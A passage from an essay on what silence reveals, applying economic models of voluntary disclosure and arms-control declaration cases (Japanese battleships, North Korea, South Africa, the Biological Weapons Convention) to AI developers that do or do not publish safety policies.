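American shops provided a natural test of unraveling in the early 1990s, before a federal law required nutrition labels on most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the law took effect. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not.

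A shopper could therefore conclude that an unlabelled dressing was not low in fat. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, so a missing label didn't show which had the most. Mathios found that the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales once the law required all of them to disclose their fat content.

Sales of the fattiest dressings fell after the new labels appeared, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing. If they had, they would have learned nothing new from the labels on the fattiest ones. This doesn't prove that shoppers were naive, because someone who correctly valued unlabelled dressings at their average would also have been unpleasantly surprised by the worst labels. Some people also buy a dressing because it is rich, which weakens the assumption that all buyers rank the products in the same order.

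Similarly, film studios sometimes release a movie without showing it to critics first, and Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that audiences underestimate how bad a sign this is.

### How well this fits AI developers

Unraveling depends on claims that outsiders can check, such as a developer's test results. If a company reports that its model could not help novices make a biological weapon, an outside tester with enough access can repeat the test. A safety policy is harder to check because it is largely a promise about what the company will do later. OpenAI has published its conditions for deploying a High-level model, but nobody can check in advance that it will keep to them.

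In the 1-to-5 example, this would be like allowing a 5 on the label of a 1. The worst companies would no longer need to stay silent, so silence would stop identifying them. Unless breaking a promise would hurt the company, the promise is close to cheap talk, a statement that a company can make at no loss to itself and that nobody can check.

The unraveling argument works better for the parts of a policy that are easier to check than for the policy as a whole. For example, an outsider can see whether a company that promised a system card with every major model has published one for its latest release, and a former employee or an auditor can confirm whether a safety committee exists. The argument also applies to gaps inside a published document. Five of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed had no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, and readers can reasonably ask why a company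 that does such testing would leave it out.

Jin and colleagues also did not allow vague reports, which AI companies are free to publish. IBM has published a statement and Samsung a set of ethics principles, but neither is a commitment with thresholds. In a 2011 experiment that allowed vague messages, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters found that senders with middling information sometimes used them, and that receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them. If the same is true of AI companies, some middling ones will have published something vague, and readers may think too well of them.

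The assumption that the sender has the information holds for safety practice but not always for test results. A developer knows whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities. If it doesn't test them, it may not know whether they have any, and it may prefer not to find out. Economists have long recognised that a seller can avoid collecting data so that nobody can later demand it. Such a developer has no bad test result to hide, but an observer asking about its safety practice would count the lack of testing as bad news.

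Silence should count most heavily against a developer on narrow questions of fact, such as whether an outside group has tested a particular model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer knows the answer, the testers can confirm it, and saying yes tells rivals very little. A company that advertises its safety work but won't answer that question deserves more suspicion than one that merely has no general policy.

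AI developers also have audiences that want different things. A regulator may like strict limits on what a model will do, while a customer may worry that those limits will interfere with legitimate work. A cautious developer could therefore lose business by describing its caution in detail. This is one of several reasons an organisation with good practice might keep quiet, and each weakens the inference from silence to bad practice.

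The people who do a company's safety work also may not decide what it publishes. In an experiment on group disclosure, Avoyan and Onuchic (*How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*) found that observers were generally more sceptical of the members with more power over the decision. By that reasoning, a missing policy would make observers more sceptical of the executives and lawyers who could have released it than of the engineers who run the tests.

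Most people who wonder about a silent developer are like the players without feedback, because they rarely learn afterwards what the developer was doing. A leak, a lawsuit or a serious accident may occasionally reveal it, but years can pass without one, and an uneventful year looks much the same whether a company was careful or lucky. They are therefore likely to think somewhat too well of silent companies.

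The laboratory experiments can't be used to estimate how much too well people think of AI companies that stay silent. The players knew that a fifth of the numbers were 1s, that disclosure was free and that every sender had a number to report, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI companies. Specialists may also make the opposite mistake and read silence too harshly, as Team B's members did with Soviet submarine detection.

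Indexes of AI policies can correct only part of the problem. METR's comparison describes what the published frameworks contain. It is most like the summary that gave players only the average of the reported numbers, which did not improve their guesses. The more successful summary also covered the numbers that senders had withheld. Jin and colleagues could produce it because their computer had recorded every hidden number, but no such record exists for AI developers.

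## Why an organisation with good practice may stay silent

In real markets, the worst sellers are seldom the only ones who stay silent, as they would be if unraveling ran its full course. Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet. Economists have explained why better sellers stay silent by dropping the assumptions of the unraveling argument one at a time. Each explanation implies a different mix of silent organisations, so what an observer should conclude from silence depends on which explanation applies.

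### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. A seller may have to pay an outside auditor to confirm its claim, or it may lose business when competitors use what it has revealed. Accountants call that loss a proprietary cost.

Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay whatever they think the quality is, and proving it costs a seller c. Let T be the quality at which a seller does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If it discloses, it keeps T − c. If it stays silent, buyers put it with everyone else below T, whose average quality is T/2. Setting the two equal gives

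T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, every seller with quality below 0.2 stays silent, and buyers value a silent seller's product at 0.1. If it costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, so the silent group includes some sellers of above-average quality. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

This result can be expressed as a Bayes factor if sellers above 0.5 count as careful and the rest as careless. At a cost of 0.3, all the careless sellers and 20% of the careful ones stay silent, so silence is 5 times as likely from a careless seller as from a careful one. At 0.4, 60% of careful sellers stay silent and the factor falls to 1.7. At any cost up to 0.25, every careful seller discloses, so silence proves carelessness, as in the original argument.

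If disclosure costs c, every organisation whose quality of practice is above 2c discloses. A moderate cost can therefore explain why a fairly careful organisation stays silent, but not why an excellent one does.

Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that sellers would do better as a group if they could all agree never to disclose. Buyers are right on average either way, so disclosure moves money between sellers without raising the total. If disclosure costs 0.3, the average seller earns 0.5 when nobody discloses and only 0.38 when the top 40% do. An industry can therefore have a shared interest in silence even when many of its members have good news.

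Smith also reports a common criticism, that the model assumes disclosure costs every firm the same. If the firms with the most to show also lose the most by showing it, the ceiling can disappear. The evidence he cites for proprietary costs is mostly about firms withholding details. For example, companies black out parts of the contracts they have to file with American regulators, and managers on calls with investors sometimes decline to answer questions about amounts, places or dates.

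### When the organisation may have nothing to report

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers would withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. In one of Dye's models, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

Keep quality running evenly from 0 to 1, make disclosure free again, and let p be the probability that a seller knows its own quality. The silent group now has two parts. A share 1 − p of all sellers know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A share pT know their quality and hide it because it is below the threshold T, and their average is T/2. A seller exactly at the threshold is worth T if it discloses, so T must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

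T = [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, T is 1/3. A quarter of all sellers have nothing to report, another quarter are hiding a number below 1/3, and the remaining half disclose. Buyers can't tell which silent sellers have nothing to report and which are hiding a low number.

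A few sellers with nothing to report can make it possible for many more to hide what they know. If p is the share of sellers with something to report, then √(1 − p) of all sellers stay silent, and the same fraction of the silent sellers have nothing to report. For example, if only 1% of sellers have nothing to report, 10% stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding something.

In this model, unlike the cost model, some excellent organisations stay silent, but only because they have no results to show. With p at 0.75 and the cutoff between careful and careless sellers again at 0.5, 25% of careful sellers and 75% of careless ones are silent, so a careless seller is three times as likely to be silent.

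The excuse of not knowing yet becomes less believable as buyers become surer that the seller must know something. Jiang infers that companies are more likely to release bad news as their earnings report approaches, or after bad news has emerged from elsewhere. A developer that released its first model last month can plausibly say that it hasn't finished its tests, but the same answer would be hard to believe after three years and several more models.

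Smith notes that the model also covers managers who have information but cannot convey it credibly. This version may be more useful for AI safety. A small developer may test its models carefully but have no outside group to confirm the results, so observers cannot tell it apart from a developer with no results.

### Choosing not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a seller has information, but a real seller can often choose whether to acquire it. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law requires disclosure, a result they called paradoxical.

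What buyers conclude from silence depends on whether disclosure is voluntary. If it is voluntary and testing is free, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller skipped the test or hid the result, so they assume the worst, and the seller may as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, and they obey, a silent seller really is untested, and buyers treat it as average, which is 3 in the 1-to-5 example. A seller that tests can also expect 3 on average, so even a small testing fee would deter it.

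*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms whose testing costs differ and are hidden from buyers. Under voluntary disclosure, the silent firms include those that never tested and those that tested and got bad results. Firms test more under this regime because they can keep a bad result to themselves. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad results but leads firms to test less, and either regime can be better for the public.

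Polinsky and Shavell argue that a government should require disclosure if it could also control testing perfectly. But testing rules tend to have gaps. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for how toxic the smoke would be.

Buyers can assume that an untested product carries average risk only if the firm has no idea what a test would show. Polinsky and Shavell point out in a footnote that if firms differ in what they expect to find, buyers should conclude that an untested product is riskier than average. AI developers are closer to this second case, because they can guess a good deal about a new model from its predecessors and from its scores on related tasks.

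### Audiences that want different things

Philip Bond and Yao Zeng offer another explanation in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An organisation may stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. One of their examples is a politician deciding whether to publish past tax returns. Some voters may admire a high income, while others would more readily excuse a low tax bill if the politician's income was also low.

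Uncertainty about the audience keeps an organisation silent only if the organisation also dislikes risk. Otherwise it could work out which disclosures give the best result on average, and unraveling would proceed from there. Suppose an AI developer's strictness is rated from 0 to 10. Half of its possible readers value it at that rating, and the other half, who want a model that refuses as little as possible, value it at 10 minus that rating. A developer at 9 that publishes its policy will be valued at 9 or 1, depending on who is reading. If silent developers are as likely to be at 1 as at 9, both kinds of reader value a silent developer at 5, so a cautious developer stays silent and gets a certain 5. A developer at 5 runs no risk by publishing, because both kinds of reader would value it at 5.

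In Bond and Zeng's model, organisations at both extremes stay silent and those in the middle disclose. If AI companies behave this way, a company's silence is evidence that its practice is either very lax or very strict, but does not help an observer tell which.

As evidence, Bond and Zeng cite a 2015 finding by Luca and Smith that the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. This supports the prediction that the best will keep quiet, but a different theory also predicts that. The finding doesn't show that the audience disagreed about what makes a good school.

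### Countersignaling

*Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) describes a theory called countersignaling, in which an organisation with a good enough reputation can show confidence by not bothering to prove itself.

Their main example is a job interview. Candidates have low, medium or high ability, worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and there are as many low candidates as high ones. Only medium and high candidates have good school grades. The interviewer will see a letter from a former boss, which is always good for high candidates, always bad for low ones and equally likely to be good or bad for medium ones. Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium candidates mention their grades.

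- A medium candidate who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is taken for a high candidate half the time and a low one otherwise, for an average of 650, so mentioning them is better.
- A high candidate who mentions them also gets 700. One who keeps quiet gets 900, because the letter rules out low ability.
- A low candidate who lies about grades could gain 300, so the arrangement holds if lying costs at least that much.

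Everyone's behaviour confirms what the interviewer believed. The letter need not always be accurate either. If high candidates get a bad letter a quarter of the time and low candidates get a good one just as often, a high candidate who keeps quiet still expects 712.5.

Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea in a 1995 experiment. They ran two versions of a game with low, medium and high senders and gave the receivers extra information in only one. Play was almost identical at first, but high senders learned to countersignal often in the version with extra information and almost never did so in the other.

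*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that even faint outside information can be enough to keep good senders silent when disclosure is free. In its example, senders above some standard can prove that they meet it, but not by how much. The receiver also has a private hint, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality. If nobody discloses, a sender of quality q can expect the receiver to estimate that quality at 1/3 + q/3. Suppose the standard is 0.4 and the receiver suspects that anyone who discloses has only just met it. A sender who discloses is then rated 0.4, while one who stays silent can expect a rating between 0.47, for the weakest sender who qualifies, and 0.67, for the best, so nobody discloses.

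In this example, such silence is stable only if the standard is below 0.5. With a harder standard, disclosure impresses even a suspicious receiver, so everyone who qualifies discloses. With an easier standard, it is also stable for every qualified sender to disclose, so the theory cannot predict which convention a profession will adopt.

Harbaugh and To also measured how often economists with doctorates used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" at 26 departments in one American state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 5% used one in their voicemail greeting, compared with 27% at the other universities. On course syllabuses, the figures were 1% and 41%.

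### Restaurant grades in Maricopa County

*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examines a larger case, restaurant inspection grades in Maricopa County, Arizona. Health inspectors there visit every restaurant unannounced twice a year. In October 2011 they began asking the manager, before each routine inspection, whether to post the resulting letter grade on the county's website. Restaurants that declined were listed there as "not participating". Posting was free, and the inspector set the grade, so the conditions were close to those that should produce full disclosure.

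Only 58% of inspections up to March 2013 led to a posted grade. Among the restaurants that declined, 49% would have earned an A.

Managers were less likely to disclose lower grades, agreeing to post 66% of the As, 49% of the Bs and 30% of the Cs and Ds. Silence was still only weak evidence of a worse kitchen. An A restaurant declined 34% of the time and a C or D restaurant 70% of the time, so a diner who saw "not participating" should have doubled the odds of a C or D relative to an A.

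Among A restaurants, the better ones were less likely to disclose. An A required no serious violations and at most three minor ones. In each restaurant's latest inspection, about 60% of A restaurants with no violations had agreed to disclose, compared with 67% of those with minor violations. A restaurants with good online reviews and good past inspections were also less likely to disclose. B restaurants showed the usual pattern, with the better ones disclosing more.

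Bederson and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- A cost of disclosure, such as the trouble of reaching an absent owner, fits the fall from A to D but not the dip among the best As.
- Managers had to decide before they knew the grade, so a nervous one might decline despite running a clean kitchen. But the As that declined had steadier past results than the As that agreed, which is the opposite of what nerves would produce.
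- A restaurant might fear that posting a good grade now would make it look bad if it declined to post a later one. This fear should also be greatest where results vary most, so it fails for the same reason.
- Diners might not look at grades, or might already know which restaurants are clean. Either could reduce disclosure, but neither easily explains why the weaker As would be keener to disclose than both the best As and the best Bs.

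They concluded that countersignaling by the best restaurants and ordinary signaling by the rest fits the data best. Bond and Zeng count the same study as support for their own theory, but that theory fits less well because it requires an audience that disagrees about what it wants, and nearly all diners want a clean kitchen.

The county published the detailed results of every inspection, and the chart for working out the grade, whether or not the restaurant agreed to post its grade. With some extra effort, diners could still work out the grade of a restaurant that declined. A spotless restaurant could therefore stay silent and trust that anyone who cared would find the record. No public body keeps a comparable record of what AI developers do, so a developer that publishes nothing cannot rely on one to show that its practices are good.

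If confident AI developers were countersignaling, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should also be silent, since they are among the developers whose safety work outsiders know most about, but all three publish frameworks. The theory does suggest, though, that the incentive to publish depends on how demanding the policy is. Almost any company can write something called a safety policy, so having one is an easy test that strong organisations may skip. A framework with numerical thresholds and an outside audit would be much harder to imitate, so a careful developer would gain more by publishing it.

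### What a rival can learn

Some disclosures help competitors. According to Smith, a firm's incentive to disclose good news depends mainly on whether the news is also good for its rivals. A firm that has cut its own production costs will gladly announce it, since rivals may respond by producing less. But news of strong demand for a product that everyone sells will attract rivals, so the firm has a reason to hide it. Disclosure can also increase price competition. Hotz and Xiao show that better-informed customers may be more willing to switch over small price differences, in which case even a firm with a high-quality product can lose by revealing its quality.

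*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI laboratories. It begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the affected systems. The announcement warned the defenders, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing".

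Ding's model has two laboratories and a group of defenders. Only the first laboratory knows whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much a report would cost to prepare. It can issue a public warning only if it has this evidence, and even then it may stay silent. The defenders respond to a warning by reducing the risk of an accident. The rival laboratory then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

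The first laboratory gains from giving a warning because an accident would hurt it too, and because outsiders may reward it. It loses if the rival accelerates, and an advanced laboratory loses more because it has a lead to protect. The rival also gains more from catching up with an advanced laboratory, but a confirmed hazard makes rushing more dangerous, which gives the rival a reason not to accelerate.

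In Ding's numerical example, a rival that accelerates gains 10 if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. The rival also loses 3 by accelerating, and another 3 once a hazard is confirmed, so accelerating after a warning is worthwhile only if the chance that the first laboratory is advanced is at least 60%. Among laboratories with hazard evidence, 70% are advanced. If the rival never accelerated, advanced and other laboratories would report equally often, so the chance after a warning would be 70% and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the chance would fall to about 44%, and accelerating would no longer be worthwhile.

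The only stable result is in between. The rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, and advanced laboratories withhold their evidence more often than others do, as shown in the first column of the table. In the second column, the total reward for reporting rises from 4 to 7. In the third, it stays at 4, but there is also a confidential channel to the defenders that the rival cannot see and that gives somewhat less protection.

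| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 7 | Reward of 4, with a private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

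Subsidising reports produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. An auditor who looked only at the published warnings would notice little change, because the evidence would be as sound as before and the mix of senders almost the same. A small subsidy still helps in this example. Accidents are lowest when the total reward is about 2.5, and above 4.95 public warnings do more harm than good. With no subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in the model, because a laboratory would not pay to issue one unless the protection outweighed the danger from the rival's haste.

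The private channel works much better. Now about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. Far fewer public warnings lead the rival to accelerate, and because warning has less of a downside, both kinds of laboratory report more of what they find.

An outside observer can infer very little from silence in this model. At a reward of 4 with no private channel, 79% of laboratories with hazard evidence keep it to themselves. An observer who was 80% confident that a laboratory had no such evidence should be only about 84% confident after hearing nothing. Many of the silent laboratories were careful enough to look for a hazard and found one.

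Ding's paper is theoretical, and its numbers are only illustrative. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The result also depends on the rival having a real chance to catch up. If the first laboratory's lead were too large to close, news of its progress would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to speak. Most importantly, the model covers warnings of particular hazards, which reveal that a laboratory has found something, and not safety policies, which mainly describe what a laboratory will do if it finds something.

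### Which reasons could explain a missing policy

A developer can publish a general safety policy without reporting any test results, so a rival would learn little from it about the developer's progress. Ding's reason for silence therefore applies to test results, but it applies to a policy only if the policy reveals that a model has already crossed a threshold.

The explanations that a developer may not know the answer or may have chosen not to test also apply mainly to silence about results, since a developer always knows whether it tests. Being unable to prove what it knows could explain silence about a policy, especially for a small company that has no outside auditor and expects readers to dismiss its promises as empty.

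The burden of publishing depends on the developer. A large company that already has an internal document should need little money or time to edit and post it. The more serious risk is that courts, customers and journalists may hold the company to what it wrote. The fear of setting a precedent explained little in Maricopa but could matter more here, because a company that publishes strict thresholds this year will have to justify loosening them later. A company that means to keep its promises has less to fear from being held to them, so this risk deters careless developers more than careful ones.

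The best innocent explanation for a missing general policy is probably that the developer's audiences want different things, and a policy would have to state how strict the developer will be. Even so, a developer worried about customers could publish its rules for catastrophic risks, since those rules would rarely affect ordinary work, and say less about everyday refusals.

The case for silence is much stronger for security details. A description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and a full account of the questions that got a model to give weapons advice could help someone repeat them. But a developer with good security reasons can black out those passages and publish the rest, as the Seoul commitments allow.

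## What refusals and gaps in arms-control declarations turned out to mean

Governments have stronger security reasons for silence than any AI developer, yet many have agreed to make declarations, official statements of their weapons, facilities or activities. Others have refused to answer or have made incomplete declarations. In several of these cases, inspectors or historians later learned the truth, so it can be compared with what outsiders had inferred.

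### How a declaration system works

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning germ weapons, had 189 member states in December 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). The treaty has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures.

Every state fills in the same forms, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, research on defence against germ weapons, vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. Members last changed the forms in 2011, according to a UN transcript from August 2025. *How to submit*, guidance from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets a deadline of 15 April for information on the previous calendar year and adds that a late report is much better than none.

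A state with nothing to report can tick a box for "nothing to declare". Without that box, a reader could not tell whether a state had no such laboratories or had ignored the form. A state that ticks the box, unlike one that sends no form, also commits itself to an answer that someone may later prove false.

The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists every state that has filed a report, but its *CBM statistics* (2024) links to a report only if the state has agreed to make it public. Outsiders can therefore tell a private report from a missing one, which they cannot do with AI developers' policies.

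Under the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, inspectors check a state's declaration by visiting the places it lists, taking samples and reading operating records. Other governments may give the inspectors intelligence about places the state left out.

### Japan's battleships, 1938

Outsiders can also question a state that has not agreed to answer. Japan let its naval treaties lapse at the end of 1936 and did not sign the new London Naval Treaty, which limited British, French and American battleships to 35,000 tons. The treaty's escalator clause let the signatories exceed that limit if an outside power built bigger ones.

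On 7 February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that the government had received "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building ships above the treaty limits. One member had heard a figure of 43,000 tons, according to Hansard (1938), the record of parliamentary debates. Two days earlier the British, American and French ambassadors had delivered notes in Tokyo asking about Japan's plans. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), requested an answer by 20 February. Without an answer that gave the necessary assurances, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships above the limits.

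Britain had thus announced in advance how it would interpret silence. Japan replied on 12 February and declined to give the information. In a passage reproduced in ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, it argued that exchanging building plans would do nothing for fair disarmament unless the powers first limited the size of their fleets. In a statement issued with the reply, Japan added that its armaments were small beside those of Britain and America, so it could not risk disclosing its plans. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that Japan also rejected the inference, seeing "no logical reasoning" in assuming, because it supplied no information, that it was building oversized ships.

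As a point of logic, this was a fair objection. Japan had taken the same line on fleet size at the London conference two years before, and a weaker navy may want secrecy whatever it is building. Suppose that an official in London already thought it 70% likely that Japan was over the limit. If Japan would refuse 95% of the time when over the limit and 50% of the time when within it, the refusal should have raised that belief only to 82%. (These numbers are invented.)

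Japan's explanation was also open to doubt. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, written by the American ambassador in December 1936, passes on press reports of a speech in which Japan's navy minister objected to the London agreement because it did not require each signatory to disclose its entire defence plans to the others. Fourteen months later, the Japanese government would not disclose even the size of its battleships.

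American officials disagreed about how much they could claim to know. Article 25 of the treaty let a signatory exceed the limits if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Article 26 let it do so if a change of circumstances materially affected its national security. The navy wanted to use Article 25. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought the government could not certify that Japan had such ships and preferred Article 26.

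Secretary of State Cordell Hull at first agreed with Davis. On 8 March, he wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship, but that Japan's refusal definitely affected American security. He could defend this position without knowing what Japan was building, because a navy that cannot rule out larger enemy ships has to plan for them.

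Soon afterwards Hull gave way on the choice of article. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed wording in which Japan's refusal left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports as true. He cited no new evidence about the ships, though in the previous telegram the refusal had justified only precautions.

Britain and the United States invoked the clause in notes published on 1 April. France said it would invoke it only if another European power exceeded the limit, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past. But on 30 June France joined them in signing a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons, according to that day's Hansard.

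The inference was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, three months before the ambassadors called, and began its sister ship *Musashi* on 29 March 1938. Their designed standard displacement was about 64,000 tons, 83% above the old limit and 42% above the new one. Japan was already building both ships, which were far bigger than anything its rivals had proposed, when Japanese naval circles told the press in April that it would have to build bigger ships if its rivals did.

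Observers could not tell from Japan's silence how far over the limit the ships were. The naval-history website NavWeaps, drawing largely on John Prados's book *Combined Fleet Decoded*, has collected the estimates that naval attachés and American intelligence made.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement in tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | American attaché in Tokyo | "considerably" over 35,000 | 16-inch |
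| About 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| About 1938 | Italian attaché | 46,000, perhaps rising to 50,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| About 1938 | Soviet attaché | barely over 35,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | American ship-design experts, from a photograph | at least 60,000 | nine 18-inch |
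| August 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | larger guns discounted |
| | Actual design | 64,000 | nine 18.1-inch |

Most of the attachés had reached the right conclusion without help from the refusal. American intelligence then became less accurate during the war. Experts worked out the correct size in 1944 but rejected it, arguing that such a ship would be impractical. Japan had encouraged the mistake by calling the guns "special type 40 cm", which is about 16 inches.

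The British question could be answered yes or no, and the Japanese navy plainly knew the answer, so ignorance could not explain Japan's refusal. But Britain and its partners had no inspectors to send. If the attachés had been wrong, three governments would have given up a limit on battleships because Japan declined to discuss its own.

### North Korea's two buildings, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and so promised not to build nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force only in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how the IAEA checked North Korea's report over the next eleven months.

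North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from its reactor's fuel once, in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It also sounded willing to be inspected. The foreign minister told visitors from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could "see anything it likes" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The visitors also said that the laboratory was missing from a list of nuclear sites that North Korea had recently given the agency. But Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, confirmed in a 1993 briefing that the laboratory was in North Korea's initial report. An observer who had seen only the earlier list would have found a gap that the full declaration did not have.

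Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from making it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from a single run should match. By July 1992 the agency could see that the plutonium matched neither the history North Korea had given for the fuel nor the waste. North Korea had probably separated plutonium on other occasions without declaring it.

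The agency then asked about places where the missing waste might be. In September its officials briefly visited two sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, but the agency later received information that it had an underground level. The United States also supplied satellite pictures of two undeclared structures of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. Someone had camouflaged them, partly by planting trees around them, according to a UN history of the dispute.

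From late 1992 the agency pressed for access to two sites, including the lower level of that building, and for permission to take samples. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and had no nuclear role, and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile third party. Blix replied that the agency only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. He later offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

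On 9 February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency formally asked North Korea for access. North Korea refused, and the agency's board then called for access as well. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the board found that North Korea had breached its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

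The refusal was stronger evidence than Japan's because North Korea could not fake what the agency was asking for. A government can put a false figure in a report, but a sample from a waste tank is close to the verifiable disclosure that the unraveling argument requires. If the buildings had been harmless, opening them would have ended the dispute, as it had at one of the sites in September. Military secrecy was a plausible excuse, but much less so after Blix offered to work around it.

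The board's finding concerned undeclared plutonium, not a finished bomb, and agency staff had said that the missing amount could be grams or kilograms. Inspectors never established which. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but by then it had separated plutonium from fuel it unloaded in 1994, so the test does not show how much it was hiding in 1992.

### South Africa's missing chapter, 1991 to 1993

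South Africa joined the same treaty in July 1991 and gave the agency its initial inventory that October. Many governments suspected that it had built nuclear weapons, since it had been enriching uranium for years without full inspection. The inventory did not mention weapons. The agreement required South Africa to list the nuclear material it had at the time, but not to describe what it had once made from that material.

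On 24 March 1993, less than two weeks after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. South Africa had been hiding a weapons programme, as outsiders had suspected.

The agency still had to check whether the inventory was complete. Its inspectors, now joined by weapons specialists, visited the former weapons sites, interviewed staff and used old operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the plants should have produced. South Africa let them go almost anywhere they asked. They found no sign that the country had left material out, and the agency accepted the declaration.

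An observer in 1992 who asked only whether South Africa was "hiding something" would have had to answer yes, but it appears not to have been hiding nuclear material, which was what mattered for the treaty. When inspectors asked for more than the original declarations contained, South Africa produced records and gave them access, while North Korea threatened to leave the treaty.

### The biological weapons forms

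No inspector checks the forms a state files under the Biological Weapons Convention against its laboratories. For most of the forms' history, fewer than half of the treaty's members filed them in any given year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security list low participation among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, a lack of people analysing them, and restrictions on who can read many of them.

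Small states usually have ordinary reasons for not filing. Their diplomats have many other reports to write, and the information is scattered across health, farming and defence ministries that may not know the forms exist. Some have no relevant laboratories and see no point in saying so, even though ticking one box would be enough. Some members also object on principle to further voluntary measures. According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, they think such measures distract from negotiating a proper verification system.

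The Soviet Union did file declarations. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held the official copies. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

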